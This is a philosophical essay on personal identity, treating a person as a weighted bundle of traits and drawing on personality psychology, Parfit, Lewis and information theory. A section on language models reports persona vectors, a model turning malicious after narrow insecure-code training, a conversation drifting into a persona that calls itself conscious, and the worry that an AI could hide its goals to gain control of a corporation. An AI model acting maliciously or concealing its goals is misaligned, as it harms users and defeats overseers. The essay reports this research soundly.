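The view also lets two people weigh traits differently without either being mistaken. In one example, two miners have an employer who will rebuild them from a stored copy if they die. Freddie cares about his psychology, so he takes more risks when the copy is recent. Johnnie cares about his body, so the copy makes no difference to him. On a desire-first view, both can be acting rationally. Register's *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?* gives a more everyday example, where one person regards a prosthetic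 limb as part of their body and another regards it as merely a tool.

Weights that depend on Anna's values look circular, because those values are among the traits being weighted. This need not make the weights impossible to determine. A rule could use the levels of all her traits at a given time, including her values, to set a weight for each. We would have to justify the rule, but we could apply it without already knowing who Anna is.

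The concerns are harder to describe without mentioning identity. When Anna dreads an operation, she seems to dread that *she* will be in pain. Desire-first theorists reply that the dread comes first, and that we call the future patient "Anna" because Anna dreads what that patient will feel. They also limit which concerns count. According to *Surviving, to Some Degree*, it must be possible for a fully rational and well-informed person to organise such attitudes around a relation. This can rule out surviving as a rubbish bin, since nobody who knew that bins have no experiences could look forward to having a bin's experiences.

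That condition works less well for a man who dreads a stranger's operation as he would his own. If being well informed includes knowing that the stranger will not be him, the account is circular. If it doesn't, it is hard to say what mistake he is making. A defender of the weighted bundle can answer that the stranger's traits don't depend on his, but then causal dependence decides what the desires were meant to decide.

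The weights also change as the agent does. Suppose faith matters most to Anna at 20 and honesty at 60. The table compares her weights at both ages with the original ones, using the same expression levels.

| Weights | Honesty | Curiosity | Sociability | Faith | Love of chess | Score between the two Annas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Faith-heavy (Anna at 20) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
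| Honesty-heavy (Anna at 60) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

Anna at 20 and Anna at 60 are the same person to degree 0.47 by the younger Anna's weights and to degree 0.82 by the older Anna's. *Surviving, to Some Degree* accepts such asymmetries and gives an example with degrees of 0.7 in one direction and 0.4 in the other. In the extreme case, an earlier stage cares only about psychology and a later one only about the body. If only the body continues, the later stage is a continuation of the earlier one by the later stage's weights, but the earlier stage expected not to survive at all.

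Numerical identity cannot work like this, because if A is B then B is A. This is one reason the paper treats survival as a relation between distinct person-stages. We could restore symmetry by averaging the two Annas' weights, which would give about 0.64. But Anna at 40 has weights too, and so does every other stage of her life. To average over all of them, we would first have to know which stages are hers.

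Another worry is that people could choose their weights to suit themselves. A man who committed fraud might stop caring about any trait he shares with his earlier self, and conclude that someone else did it. A person's concerns also don't always match what seems central to who they are. Someone may hate his temper and want no future self to have it, even though he and everyone who knows him think it is a large part of who he is.

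Concerns can even conflict within one person. Register describes experiments by Nichols and Bruno (2010) in which 72% of participants said that a man whose memories had all been wiped would feel a later pain. Yet when Nichols and Bruno asked people directly, over 80% disagreed that a future person could be them without any of their memories. Register's solution is to use the conditions people would settle on if they fully integrated their beliefs about themselves. For example, someone may think she needs her body only because she thinks it preserves her point of view. If she learned that her point of view could continue without her body, she would give up that requirement. This solution resolves inconsistent concerns, but it doesn't help with the fraudster, whose attitudes may be perfectly consistent.

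### The judgement of others

If people cannot be trusted to weigh their own traits, perhaps others should do it. Much of what depends on identity, such as debts, promises and punishment, affects other people. If a community agreed on one set of weights, Anna would get the same score in both directions, and the fraudster couldn't escape by changing what he cares about.

People seem to agree to some extent on which traits count most. In five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that people consider moral traits more essential to identity than any other part of the mind. They considered memory fairly important, especially autobiographical and emotional memory, and perception and lower-level cognition least important. As Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe the method, participants imagined that another person's traits had changed and reported how much this would change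 the person.

*Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes a 2015 follow-up in which Strohminger and Nichols studied relatives of people with dementia, including Alzheimer's disease, or with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Moral decline did the most to make patients seem like different people, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Because the relatives had seen real changes, their reports are better evidence than judgments about imaginary ones, though the relatives may also have been describing how the illness had changed their relationship with the patient.

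Feldman and Wong (2025) also successfully replicated the 2014 finding, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online record of replications. They compared morality with ideology and religion as well.

Register reports that Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) found that people think some traits cause more of a person's other traits than others do, and that people judge changes to these causally central traits more disruptive to identity. This suggests weighting each trait by how much else in the person actually depends on it, which would make the weights independent of opinion. But causing other traits can't be enough to earn a large weight. An underactive thyroid can affect a patient's mood, energy and memory, yet hardly anyone would call the thyroid the core of her identity.

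The direction of a change also matters. Kevin Tobia (2015) compared a man who became cruel after an accident with one who became kind, and people were more willing to say that the man who became cruel was no longer the same person. The similarity score is the same for both changes, whatever the weights. To match people's judgements, a defender would have to give a loss of kindness more weight than an equal gain.

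This pattern may have more to do with what people approve of than with identity. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated an earlier experiment with 803 Americans. Participants again judged that morally good changes reflect a person's "true self" more than bad ones do, although the effect was about half the original size on a standard measure (0.20, down from 0.39). If we think people are good deep down, we will see a thief who reforms as becoming his true self, and a judge who becomes corrupt as losing it. People who disagree about what is good will then disagree about who is still the same person. Anna's old congregation may think she has lost her true self, while her atheist brother thinks she is now closer to it.

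The priority of moral traits may also depend partly on how the studies are designed. *The Aesthetic Self* first asked each participant how important an area of life, such as music, was to them, then asked them to imagine a single change in it, so that they would picture it vividly. It found that changes in aesthetic taste can play a role similar to moral changes, whereas earlier studies had found taste less central. The opening question may well have made music seem more important, but a list of many possible changes could just as easily make each one seem less real.

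How much weight other people give each trait may also depend on their relationship with the person. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes this for robots that people live with for years. In Ru's theory, an owner judges whether a robot is still the same one after an update or a move to a new body by giving unequal weight to its voice and body, its behaviour, and their shared history. Ru has not yet tested the theory, and warns against assuming that the human ranking of traits applies to AI. If the theory is right, two members of one household could weigh the same robot's features differently. A woman's husband and her colleagues may also weigh her traits differently.

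### Identity or likeness

These experiments may not be about persistence. Asking how much a person would change assumes that she persists, so the answers may be about likeness. The phrase "still Jim", used in earlier studies, is also ambiguous. In one of those studies, Blok and colleagues (2005) asked participants to rate from 0 to 9 whether the recipient of Jim's brain was still Jim. The mean rating was 6.6 if his memories survived and 2.0 if they did not.

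Register reports that Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016) ran a version of the study in which they first explained the difference between qualitative similarity and numerical identity to some of the participants. When they then asked whether the patient was *numerically* the same person, memory loss made no significant difference to the answers. This experiment, the most relevant to the weighted-bundle view, suggests that many people who say "he's not the same person" would, if pressed, agree that he is the same man and has changed, as Parfit supposed.

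Register replies that Tobia's participants can't have been judging only similarity, because similarity depends on how much someone changes, not on whether the change is for better or worse. But Tversky found that ordinary judgements of similarity do depend on direction. Kindness may also stand out more than cruelty in our idea of a person. The effect of direction is therefore weak evidence that participants had numerical identity in mind.

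So the experiments are better evidence of how much each trait counts toward likeness than toward persistence. This suits a defender who only wants to measure how much of the old Anna is left, but one who wants to say whether Anna still exists would need studies that test more than memory and ask explicitly about numerical identity.

### What the weights do to a threshold

The older Anna fails a threshold of 0.5 with the faith-heavy weights but passes one of 0.8 with the honesty-heavy weights. The experiments on moral traits support something like the honesty-heavy weights, but the young Anna would insist on the faith-heavy ones, which make her less similar to her older self than to the average stranger, who scores about 0.67.

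With other weights, the older Anna can score anything between her worst match (0.2) and her best (0.9), so for any threshold in that range, some weights let her pass and others make her fail. It is no use arguing about whether the threshold should be 0.6 or 0.7 until we have settled the weights, because anyone free to choose them can get either verdict.

Often, though, the weights don't matter. If each of Anna's traits today matches yesterday's to at least 0.95, her score is at least 0.95 whatever weights we use. Someone who has changed almost completely in every respect also gets a low score under any weights. The weights matter when some traits have changed a lot and others hardly at all, as after a religious conversion, a brain injury or the onset of dementia. People also ask most often in these cases whether someone is still the same person.

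## How dealings with the environment form the bundle

Anna's sociability level of 0.4 at age 20 is an average. She may talk to everyone at one party and spend the next one alone in the kitchen. The average depends on how many parties she goes to and who else is there, so it partly reflects where she spends her time.

### Traits as distributions

Psychologists study this with experience sampling, in which people report several times a day how they have just been behaving. Each report records a personality *state*. A state has the same content as a trait but applies for a shorter time, as *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* explains. The psychologist William Fleeson treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states. Someone's extraversion is then how often she is silent, fairly talkative or the loudest person in the room, and her expression level is the mean of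 that distribution.

Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined fifteen such studies, with over 20,000 reports in which participants described their behaviour during the previous half hour. According to *How Stable, Really?*, people's scores on ordinary trait questionnaires predicted their average behaviour, but a typical person also regularly showed most levels of most states. Behaviour varied more within one person than between people.

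*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* found that, in over 900 people across six days, differences between people accounted for only 16% of the variance in extraversion and 26% in neuroticism and agreeableness. Part of the gap between extraversion and the other two traits may come from the questions, since people easily notice going from quiet to talkative, while few go from trusting to distrustful within a few hours.

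These percentages are consistent with people having lasting traits. If each person's reports vary independently around her own mean, a share of 16% implies that single reports at two different times correlate at only 0.16 across people, but averages of thirty reports would correlate at about 0.85. A person-stage therefore has to be long enough to include many occasions, perhaps several weeks for a trait like sociability. Otherwise, its expression levels will mostly reflect what happened on a particular day.

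### If-then patterns

Some of the variation within a person is also predictable. Studies that compared people's behaviour across situations typically found that behaviour in one situation was a poor guide to behaviour in another. One of these, in 1929, was Theodore Newcomb's study of extraversion in 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. Psychologists had expected a conscientious person, for example, to be more conscientious than others in nearly every situation.

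In a study published in 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright returned to a summer camp, where observers watched 53 children for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. The observers recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression in five situations: when another child teased or approached the child, and when an adult praised, warned or punished the child. The researchers then compared each child's pattern of behaviour on two sets of occasions and found that many patterns were fairly stable. One child might be unusually aggressive when adults warned him but not when other children teased him, while another who was equally aggressive overall might show the opposite pattern.

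Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, explain such if-then patterns by how people interpret situations, what they expect, feel and want, and how these affect one another. For example, a boy gets angry at a warning if he takes it as an insult, but not if he takes it as concern. On this theory, the organisation of these processes produces the behaviour and lasts across situations, so behaviour that changes with the situation can be evidence of an unchanged personality.

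We can write the expression level as a function of the situation. Let a(s) be someone's level in situation s, and p(s) the share of her time that she spends in it. Her overall level is then

a = p(s₁)a(s₁) + p(s₂)a(s₂) + … + p(sₖ)a(sₖ)

Suppose Anna's sociability is 0.8 among friends and 0.2 among strangers throughout her life. At 20 she spends a third of her social time with friends, so her overall level is 0.4. At 60 she spends two thirds of it with friends, so her overall level is 0.6. These are the levels she had in the original table, where the difference took 0.03 off her similarity score. If we compare her sociability situation by situation, it hasn't changed, and the score rises from 0.69 to 0.72.

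Comparing two people in each situation can also reveal a difference that doesn't show up in their averages. Suppose one boy's aggression is 0.8 when other children tease him and 0.2 when adults warn him, and another boy's is the reverse. If both situations are equally common, both boys average 0.5, even though they differ by 0.6 in each situation.

If Anna at 60 moves to a city where she knows hardly anyone, and friends make up only a tenth of her company, her average sociability drops to 0.26 within days, but her if-then pattern stays the same. It would be odd to say that the move had made her less like herself, so a defender of the weighted bundle has good reason to count patterns rather than averages.

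The drawback is that someone has to make more choices about which situations to distinguish and how much each one counts. For example, "when teased" could become "when teased by an older boy in front of friends". Anna will also never face some situations. Nobody knows how brave she would be in a war, though her friends might consider that one of the most important things about her.

### How surroundings change traits

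New surroundings can change the pattern itself if someone stays in them long enough. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), Joshua Jackson and colleagues followed young German men from secondary school. The men who later entered the military were already less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience at school than those who did not. After training, recruits were less agreeable than a control group, and the difference remained five years later, when the men had moved on to college or jobs.

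There is similar evidence for relationships. Franz Neyer and Jens Asendorpf questioned 489 young German adults twice, four years apart, for *Personality–Relationship Transaction in Young Adulthood* (2001). People who started a partnership matured more; for example, their neuroticism fell further. But traits predicted later changes in relationships much better than relationships predicted later changes in traits.

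In *Work Experiences and Personality Development in Young Adulthood* (2003), Brent Roberts, Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt followed New Zealanders from 18 to 26 and found that the traits that led people into certain working conditions were often the ones those conditions then strengthened. A confident person may get a job with responsibility and become more confident by doing it. Baumert, Schmitt and colleagues argue in *Integrating Personality Structure, Personality Process, and Personality Development* that psychologists need to study how traits are organised, how they produce behaviour and how they develop together, and the feedback between traits and work is a good reason to do so.

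None of these researchers assigned people to armies, partners or jobs at random, so some of the apparent effects may come from differences they did not measure. The evidence that traits and surroundings are correlated is stronger than the evidence about how much either causes the other.

Feedback of this kind fits the causal requirement fairly well, because a trait that helped to choose the surroundings also helped to produce its own later level. But surroundings can also determine a trait's later level regardless of its earlier one. A barracks might make every recruit equally punctual, whatever he was like before. A recruit who was already that punctual would leave with the same level he arrived with, but his later punctuality wouldn't depend on his earlier punctuality. The formula would then give him no credit for the trait, even though its level never changed. A defender could reply that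 some of his old punctuality still acts as a separate cause alongside the drill. To check this, she would have to examine how the trait works inside him, not only its level before and after.

### Relations as part of the self

So far the surroundings have only been causes of traits. In *A Theory of the Relational Self*, Wallace (2019) makes relations to them part of the self. On her *cumulative network model*, a self is a network of traits, many of which are relations to other people and places. She objects that philosophers who identify a person with a mind or with an organism look for the self inside a container, either the head or the body.

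Wallace's example is a woman called Lindsey, who is a mother, novelist, English speaker, Irish Catholic and philosophy professor, and is left-handed and afraid of heights. Being a mother requires having a child, not just believing that one does, and it may involve genes, law and years of feeding and comforting. Traits also depend on one another, as when a dancer loses a leg and with it the identity of being a dancer. Wallace doesn't assign numerical weights, but she allows that being a feminist may matter a great deal to Lindsey's overall character and being a cousin very little, or the other way round. No single trait has to persist for Lindsey to remain the same person, as long as a sufficient cluster does.

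The network is cumulative because a self at any time includes its past. Wallace compares it to a game of chess, in which the current position results from all the earlier moves and limits the later ones. Lindsey lived in New Jersey when she was one, which remains part of her history at 35 even though it no longer matters to what she is like. An immigrant may give up his citizenship and still be someone who grew up in another country. So on Wallace's model, moving house changes one of a person's traits without replacing the person, and how much it changes her depends on what the place meant to her.

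It is less clear where a person ends. Wallace considers imprecise boundaries an acceptable drawback, and denies that a child is part of its mother even though their relation helps make each of them who they are. But relations can end without anything changing inside the person. If a woman's husband dies abroad, she stops being a wife before she hears about it. If marriage had a large weight, the score comparing her with her earlier self would fall when he died, even though she felt no different. The drop seems a reasonable measure of how much her life has changed, but not of how much of her is left.

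Wallace's model works better for debts and blame. Wallace holds that people with severe dementia are still the same selves because they are still parents, spouses and speakers of their language, and other people help to keep these relations going. They therefore remain the right people to hold responsible for what they did, although their condition affects what we can reasonably ask of them. Relatives who say that a patient seems like a different person may be right that the patient's character has changed, but it doesn't follow that the patient's earlier debts now belong to someone else.

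Anna's history is what happened to *Anna*, so we can't use it to decide whether the woman of 60 is Anna unless we already know from something else, such as a chain of causes, which past is the woman's. A defender of the weighted bundle might want to add history to the list of traits to exclude Ben, the stranger who resembles Anna, but would first need that other way to identify the woman's past.

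The philosopher Shaun Gallagher's *A Pattern Theory of Self* (2013) includes even more, describing a self as a pattern of bodily, experiential, emotional, social, cognitive and narrative features, along with a person's situation and the things she identifies with, such as her clothes and home. The pattern can differ between selves, and a self may lack some of these features. Of the accounts that include relations, this one is the easiest to turn into a weighted bundle, since we could give each kind of feature a weight for each person. Moving house would then change a person directly, a little for someone who regards houses as shelter and a lot for a farmer whose family has been on the same land for generations. But Gallagher gives no rule for deciding whether an important possession is part of the self or only something the self cares about.

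### What a system carries forward

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, look for such a rule without assuming in advance where any individual ends. They imagine visitors to another planet who have to find its living things without knowing what they look like. They propose that an individual is whatever carries information from its own past into its future, and that it can do so to a greater or lesser degree.

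To measure this, they divide everything observed into a system, with state S, and its environment, with state E, and ask how well these predict the system's next state, S′. The mutual information I(S′; S) is the number of bits by which knowing S reduces our uncertainty about S′, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(S′; S | E) is the further reduction we get from S if we already know E. In a later version of the paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) distinguish three measures:

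- *Organismal individuality*, A* = I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state tells us about its next one.
- *Colonial individuality*, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's present state adds once we know the environment.
- *Environmental determination*, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds once we know the system.

For example, suppose the system is Anna's daily choice of whether to practise the piano, and the environment is her housemate's choice. We start with no idea what either will do, so each choice has one bit of uncertainty. In the first three cases below, the housemate decides by tossing a coin every day.

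| What happens | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna always repeats her own last choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anna copies what her housemate did the day before | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anna repeats her last choice if her housemate practised that day, and otherwise reverses it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both always repeat their own last choice, and their choices always match | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, each woman's choice helps predict Anna's next one only when combined with the other's. Krakauer and colleagues associate this kind of dependence with microbes and colonies, whose future depends on continual interaction with their surroundings. In the fourth, either woman's choice alone is enough to predict Anna's next one. We attribute this predictability to Anna if we use A* and to her housemate if we use A, although the women's behaviour is the same either way.

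To find the boundary of an individual, Krakauer and colleagues propose adding to the system until the additions no longer improve the prediction. Adding an animal's metabolism helps predict what it will do, but adding a second animal's limbs is unlikely to. In the later version, they acknowledge that A* and A never fall as the system grows, so finding an exact boundary requires a further rule that penalises size.

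There are also a great many boundaries to try. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is over a thousand trillion for 50 variables. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter definition, under which an individual predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse, so the measure must be able to fall as the system grows.

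Individuality in this sense can be gained and lost. *Community First Theory* applies such measures to dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. When the group was small and the cells had recently divided, 97% of them were strongly coupled to the others. Once there were eight cells, 27% had become largely self-determined, and some coupling returned before the next division.

On this approach, Anna's house is part of her only if including it improves our predictions of her by more than the penalty for size, which it usually won't. But consider an old man with a failing memory who manages because every cup and key has its place and there are notes on the doors. His house may predict his day better than anything in his head, so if the penalty is small enough, the house is part of him, and moving him would remove that part. This fits what families see when such a move goes badly. But the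 answer depends on the size of the penalty, and nobody has yet given a reason to set it at any particular level.

The measures are also a poor source of weights for traits. The first row of the table shows 1 bit because we don't know at the start whether Anna practises. If we only have the record of one man's life, and he is honest every day, there is no uncertainty for his past honesty to reduce. The trait then carries 0 bits, even though his friends might well think it the most important thing about him. We could avoid this by comparing him with other people who might have been in his place, but then his individuality would depend on who else we included.

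### Measuring and changing character in language models

Researchers can change a language model's traits by roughly a chosen amount and see what else changes, which nobody can do with a person. As a model processes text, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers called activations. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when it showed a trait, such as flattering the user, with its activations when it showed the opposite. The difference gives a direction, which they call a *persona vector*. How far the activations lie along this direction helps predict whether the model is about to show the trait. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

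Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Chen and colleagues found seven such directions in two small models: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The directions are not independent, and further training can shift several at once. This is a problem for a formula that adds traits up separately. In one experiment, a model trained only to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Beckmann and Butlin, such training moves the model along an "evil" direction that already exists. So a narrow experience can change the whole character, much as Mischel and Shoda would expect if what lasts is an organisation rather than a list of traits.

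A model's possible characters may also differ in fewer ways than a list of traits suggests. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Beckmann and Butlin report that 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variance between roles in one model, compared with 8 and 19 in the other two. In all three, the most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which are close to the usual helpful assistant, to roles like demon and nomad.

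A conversation can move a model along this direction. In one test, a user kept asking a model to attend to its own experience, and the model gradually began to describe itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call this character Aura, a name they take from the philosopher David Chalmers. When researchers limited how far the activations could move from the assistant, Aura did not appear.

Beckmann and Butlin then ran two small experiments of their own on Qwen 3 32B. They first kept the model close to the assistant only while it was writing. While it was reading the user's messages, its activations along the same direction were nearly the same as in an ordinary Aura conversation. The model seems to have used this direction to represent the user while it read, whichever character was writing. Aura would then exist only intermittently, though Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that Aura remains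 in between because the model is ready to return to that state, much as a sleeping pianist keeps her skill.

A language model stores intermediate results for the earlier text in a conversation and uses them when it writes the next word. In the second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin left the text of an Aura conversation unchanged but shifted the stored results for the model's own messages by about 15% towards the assistant. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 for the assistant to 9 for Aura.

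This test used one model and one conversation, but it is unusually direct evidence that a character can persist because later states depend on earlier ones. The words of the conversation were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. Showing that the causal requirement is met takes this kind of evidence, which studies of human personality can rarely provide.

These models might also provide a threshold that isn't arbitrary. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that some characters are stable regions that a model tends to settle into and does not easily leave. If so, moving within a region would be like a change of mood, and crossing into another would be a change of character. They see partial evidence that the assistant, the evil character and Aura are such regions, but nothing like this is known for Anna.

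### Who has the character

Suppose three people each talk to the same model, and each conversation begins with the assistant and drifts into Aura. If there are any minds here, Beckmann and Butlin think three ways of counting them deserve to be taken seriously:

| View | What counts as one mind | Minds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | The running of one model in one conversation | 3 |
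| Instance-persona | A part of a conversation with one character | 6 |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one character | 2 |

The virtual-instance view fits how we usually treat people. The railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and rude after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was no longer Gage, but most philosophers think the same man survived. Aura also has access to everything the assistant worked out earlier in the conversation, just as Gage had his old memories. However, if the assistant and Aura have incompatible values, they are easier to understand as two agents than as one very inconsistent agent.

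The model-persona view explains why a user who loses her account and starts again feels that she has got Aura back. But the two Auras share no memories, and one may believe something that the other denies. They are alike because the same mechanisms produced both, and neither depends on the other. Under a weighted bundle without a causal requirement, they would be almost the same individual, but the causal formula would give them a score of 0.

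It also matters which model is running. Beckmann and Butlin describe Claude writing a second line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and it guided the words that followed. If the service switched to another model halfway through the line, the new model would receive the text but not the old model's internal states, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a reason to count two minds. Chalmers prefers to count one continuing thread, since the conversation carries on.

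Loi argues that we can recognise a character without settling any of this. A listener can tell that a new guitar solo sounds like David Gilmour even if someone else plays it, and a user can find a reply "so Claude" without knowing what, if anything, Claude is. The same character can appear in another model or in a human parody, and one continuing conversation can lose the character it began with. Loi admits that nobody has yet shown that users recognise more than favourite phrases, and proposes testing users on replies with those phrases and brand names removed.

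Asking the models would not settle the matter either. As Loi describes it, *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Douglas and colleagues, distinguishes six things a model could take itself to be: its weights (here meaning the numbers fixed by training), a single instance, a collective of instances, a lineage of models, a character, or a system together with its tools and surroundings. Its experiments tested whether models can adopt these identities and whether doing so affects their behaviour. Loi points out that adopting a boundary does not make it the true one. Likewise, people can sincerely identify with a football club without being part of it.

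The law may need a way to identify individual AI agents before philosophers agree on one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that penalties can influence an AI agent only if they fall on something with stable and coherent goals, and that no model, instance or conversation reliably has them. They propose corporations that humans own and AIs run. An AI in charge of such a corporation would risk losing its money and computing power if it shared control with AIs that had other goals, so it would have a strong reason to choose its partners carefully. Badly run corporations would fail, and over time the survivors should each pursue a coherent set of goals. The environment would then shape an agent's traits and, through property and competition, also determine which AIs belonged to the agent. Whether this would work depends on how well AIs can judge one another's goals,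 and an AI that was good at hiding its own could still gain a share of control.

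## Gradual change and long chains of small steps

Suppose Anna loses the 0.31 in equal yearly steps between the ages of 20 and 60. She then loses 0.00775 a year, so each year she scores about 0.992 against the year before. With a threshold of 0.7, every yearly step passes easily, but Anna at 60 scores only 0.69 against Anna at 20 and fails.

Having similar enough traits cannot be the same as identity, because identity is transitive and this relation is not. Anna at 58 scores just over 0.705 against Anna at 20, so they count as the same person. Anna at 59 also counts as the same person as Anna at 58. But Anna at 59 scores just under 0.698 against Anna at 20, so those two count as different people.

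Moving the threshold doesn't help much. As long as the traits have room to change, enough small steps will leave the last stage too different from the first to meet the threshold. A threshold of exactly 1 would make the relation transitive, but then nobody could become slightly less shy and still be the same person. So would a threshold low enough for any two people to pass, but it would make everyone the same person.

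### What a chain of steps guarantees

The scores do obey a weaker rule. Take any three bundles A, B and C, and keep the weights fixed. On each trait, the difference between A and C is at most the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, just as a direct route is never longer than a detour. If we multiply by the weights and add up the traits, the same holds for the total differences. Each total difference is 1 minus a score, so

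1 − S(A, C) ≤ (1 − S(A, B)) + (1 − S(B, C))

which rearranges to

S(A, C) ≥ S(A, B) + S(B, C) − 1

If A and B score 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C score at least 0.8. Over n steps that each reduce the score by e, the two ends score at least 1 − ne. For Anna, this minimum is 1 − 40 × 0.00775, or 0.69. Her actual score equals the minimum because each of her traits moves in one direction throughout. Someone whose traits drifted back and forth would finish closer to their starting point. With a loss of 0.01 per step, the minimum is 0.5 after fifty steps and 0 after a hundred. From then on, the two ends could have any score, even though each step is a near-perfect match.

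The causal version of the score obeys the same rule, as long as dependence carries over from one link to the next. The rule fails if the weights change. If each stage were scored by the weights of the stage before it, Anna could lose her faith during years when she gave it little weight. Every step would score high, but the total loss would be severe by the weights she had at 20.

The rule also helps explain why arguments from small steps are so persuasive. "If Anna is the same person at one age, she is the same person a year later" sounds true at every age, but applying it forty times implies that Anna at 60 is the same person she was at 20. This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and can never say which removal stopped it being a heap. In one standard fuzzy logic, if the second half of an "if" sentence is less true than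 the first, the sentence falls short of full truth by the difference. Each sentence about Anna is then about 0.992 true. We accept all forty because each is nearly true, but their shortfalls add up to 0.31.

### Parfit's chains and the number of links

Parfit requires only continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections, so the two ends need not resemble each other. A defender of the weighted bundle can likewise count two stages as the same person if a chain of stages joins them and each stage meets the threshold when compared with the next. Anna at 60 then counts as the same person as her earlier self, and the relation is transitive.

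Chains also make the pace of change matter, which the score alone does not. If a surgeon gave Anna at 20 all the traits she would otherwise have had at 60, the score would still be 0.69, but the change would be a single link and would fall below a threshold of 0.7. Many people would worry more about the surgery than about the same change over forty years of ordinary life.

Parfit counts a link as strong if it has at least half the direct connections that hold over an ordinary day, so if such a day preserves 4,000 connections, 2,000 are enough. He doesn't explain why he chose half, saying only that there must be enough connections. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), Gustafsson cites Anthony Brueckner's objection that this number has no obvious significance. Gustafsson adds that a threshold may suit an account of identity, which is all-or-nothing, but suits an account of what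 matters in survival less well, because such an account should allow for degrees.

If a test of identity requires a person to keep at least half of her mental features from one day to the next, the choice of a day matters as much as the choice of half. Suppose a woman has 4,000 mental features, and each night she keeps a random half and replaces the rest with new ones. She passes the test every day, but after ten nights only about four of the original features remain. Another woman with 4,000 features loses 60% of them in a stroke and none afterwards. She fails the test, although she still has 1,600 of them. If the test required nine tenths instead of half, a woman who kept just enough to pass each night would take about 66 nights to get down to four original features, but anyone who lost 11% in one night would count as having ceased to exist.

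A chain can also break when nobody thinks a life has ended. In a case that Gustafsson discusses, an officer who captures a flag remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he still remembers the flogging but has forgotten everything from the capture of the flag until his old age. If only memories count, no chain leads forward from the officer to the general. In Parfit's shorter version, a sleeping pill makes someone forget the half-hour before he fell asleep. Gustafsson points out that if such chains were what mattered, learning during that half-hour that the pill was a fatal poison would be no worse than learning that it was this sleeping pill.

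A bundle of traits does better than memory alone here. The general may still have the officer's courage and convictions, and have them because the officer did. We could also connect the two men by a chain that runs from one back to the boy and then forward to the other, but such a chain would also connect the two people who result when one person divides.

### When the ends have nothing in common

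Continuity can hold between two stages that have nothing in common. In his 1971 paper, Parfit imagined beings whose bodies last forever while their memories, plans and characters gradually give way to others. Each is continuous with its whole past, so by the chain rule each is immortal. But if one of them said "I once spent some time in the mountains", its listeners could not assume that it remembered the mountains, or that its character then resembled its character now. Parfit suggested that such beings use "I" only for the times to which they are closely connected, and speak of "an earlier self" after any marked change. Each speaker can choose where to switch, and speakers who choose differently are not mistaken.

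Suppose surgeons replace a thousandth of someone's psychology every night with part of a character they have invented. After a thousand nights, or about three years, no memory, value or habit of the original person remains. The change each day is small enough to pass Parfit's test easily, so by that test the invented character is the original person, but would not be if the surgeons had made all the changes in one night.

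A defender of the weighted bundle should find the chain rule awkward, because she holds that a person is her traits, and the rule allows a person to survive losing every trait she started with. The defender could use chains to decide whether Anna still exists and the score to measure how much of her character is left. But then the score measures only likeness, and being the same person is no longer a matter of degree.

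### Methuselah

According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis differs from the standard psychological theory by requiring direct connections between the ends of a chain for identity. He accepts that a long-lived human body would therefore belong to different people at different times.

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), Lewis treats a person as made up of person-stages. He calls two stages R-related if they are mentally continuous and connected in the way that matters for survival. All of a person's stages must be R-related to one another, and the person must include every stage that is R-related to all of them. Without this second condition, someone's stages from the present century would make up an extra person. Lewis can accept that the R-relation is not transitive, because it holds between stages, while identity holds between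 whole persons.

Lewis's test case is the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. Lewis supposes, for simplicity, that two of Methuselah's stages are R-related exactly when they are no more than 137 years apart. Methuselah at 200 is then R-related to himself at 100 and at 300, but those two are not R-related to each other. So every unbroken stretch of 137 years in his life is a person, and nothing longer is. One person exists from his birth until he is 137, another begins a day later, and the last begins when he is 832. Because a person begins at every moment in between, infinitely many people share Methuselah's body, though only seven could occupy it one after another.

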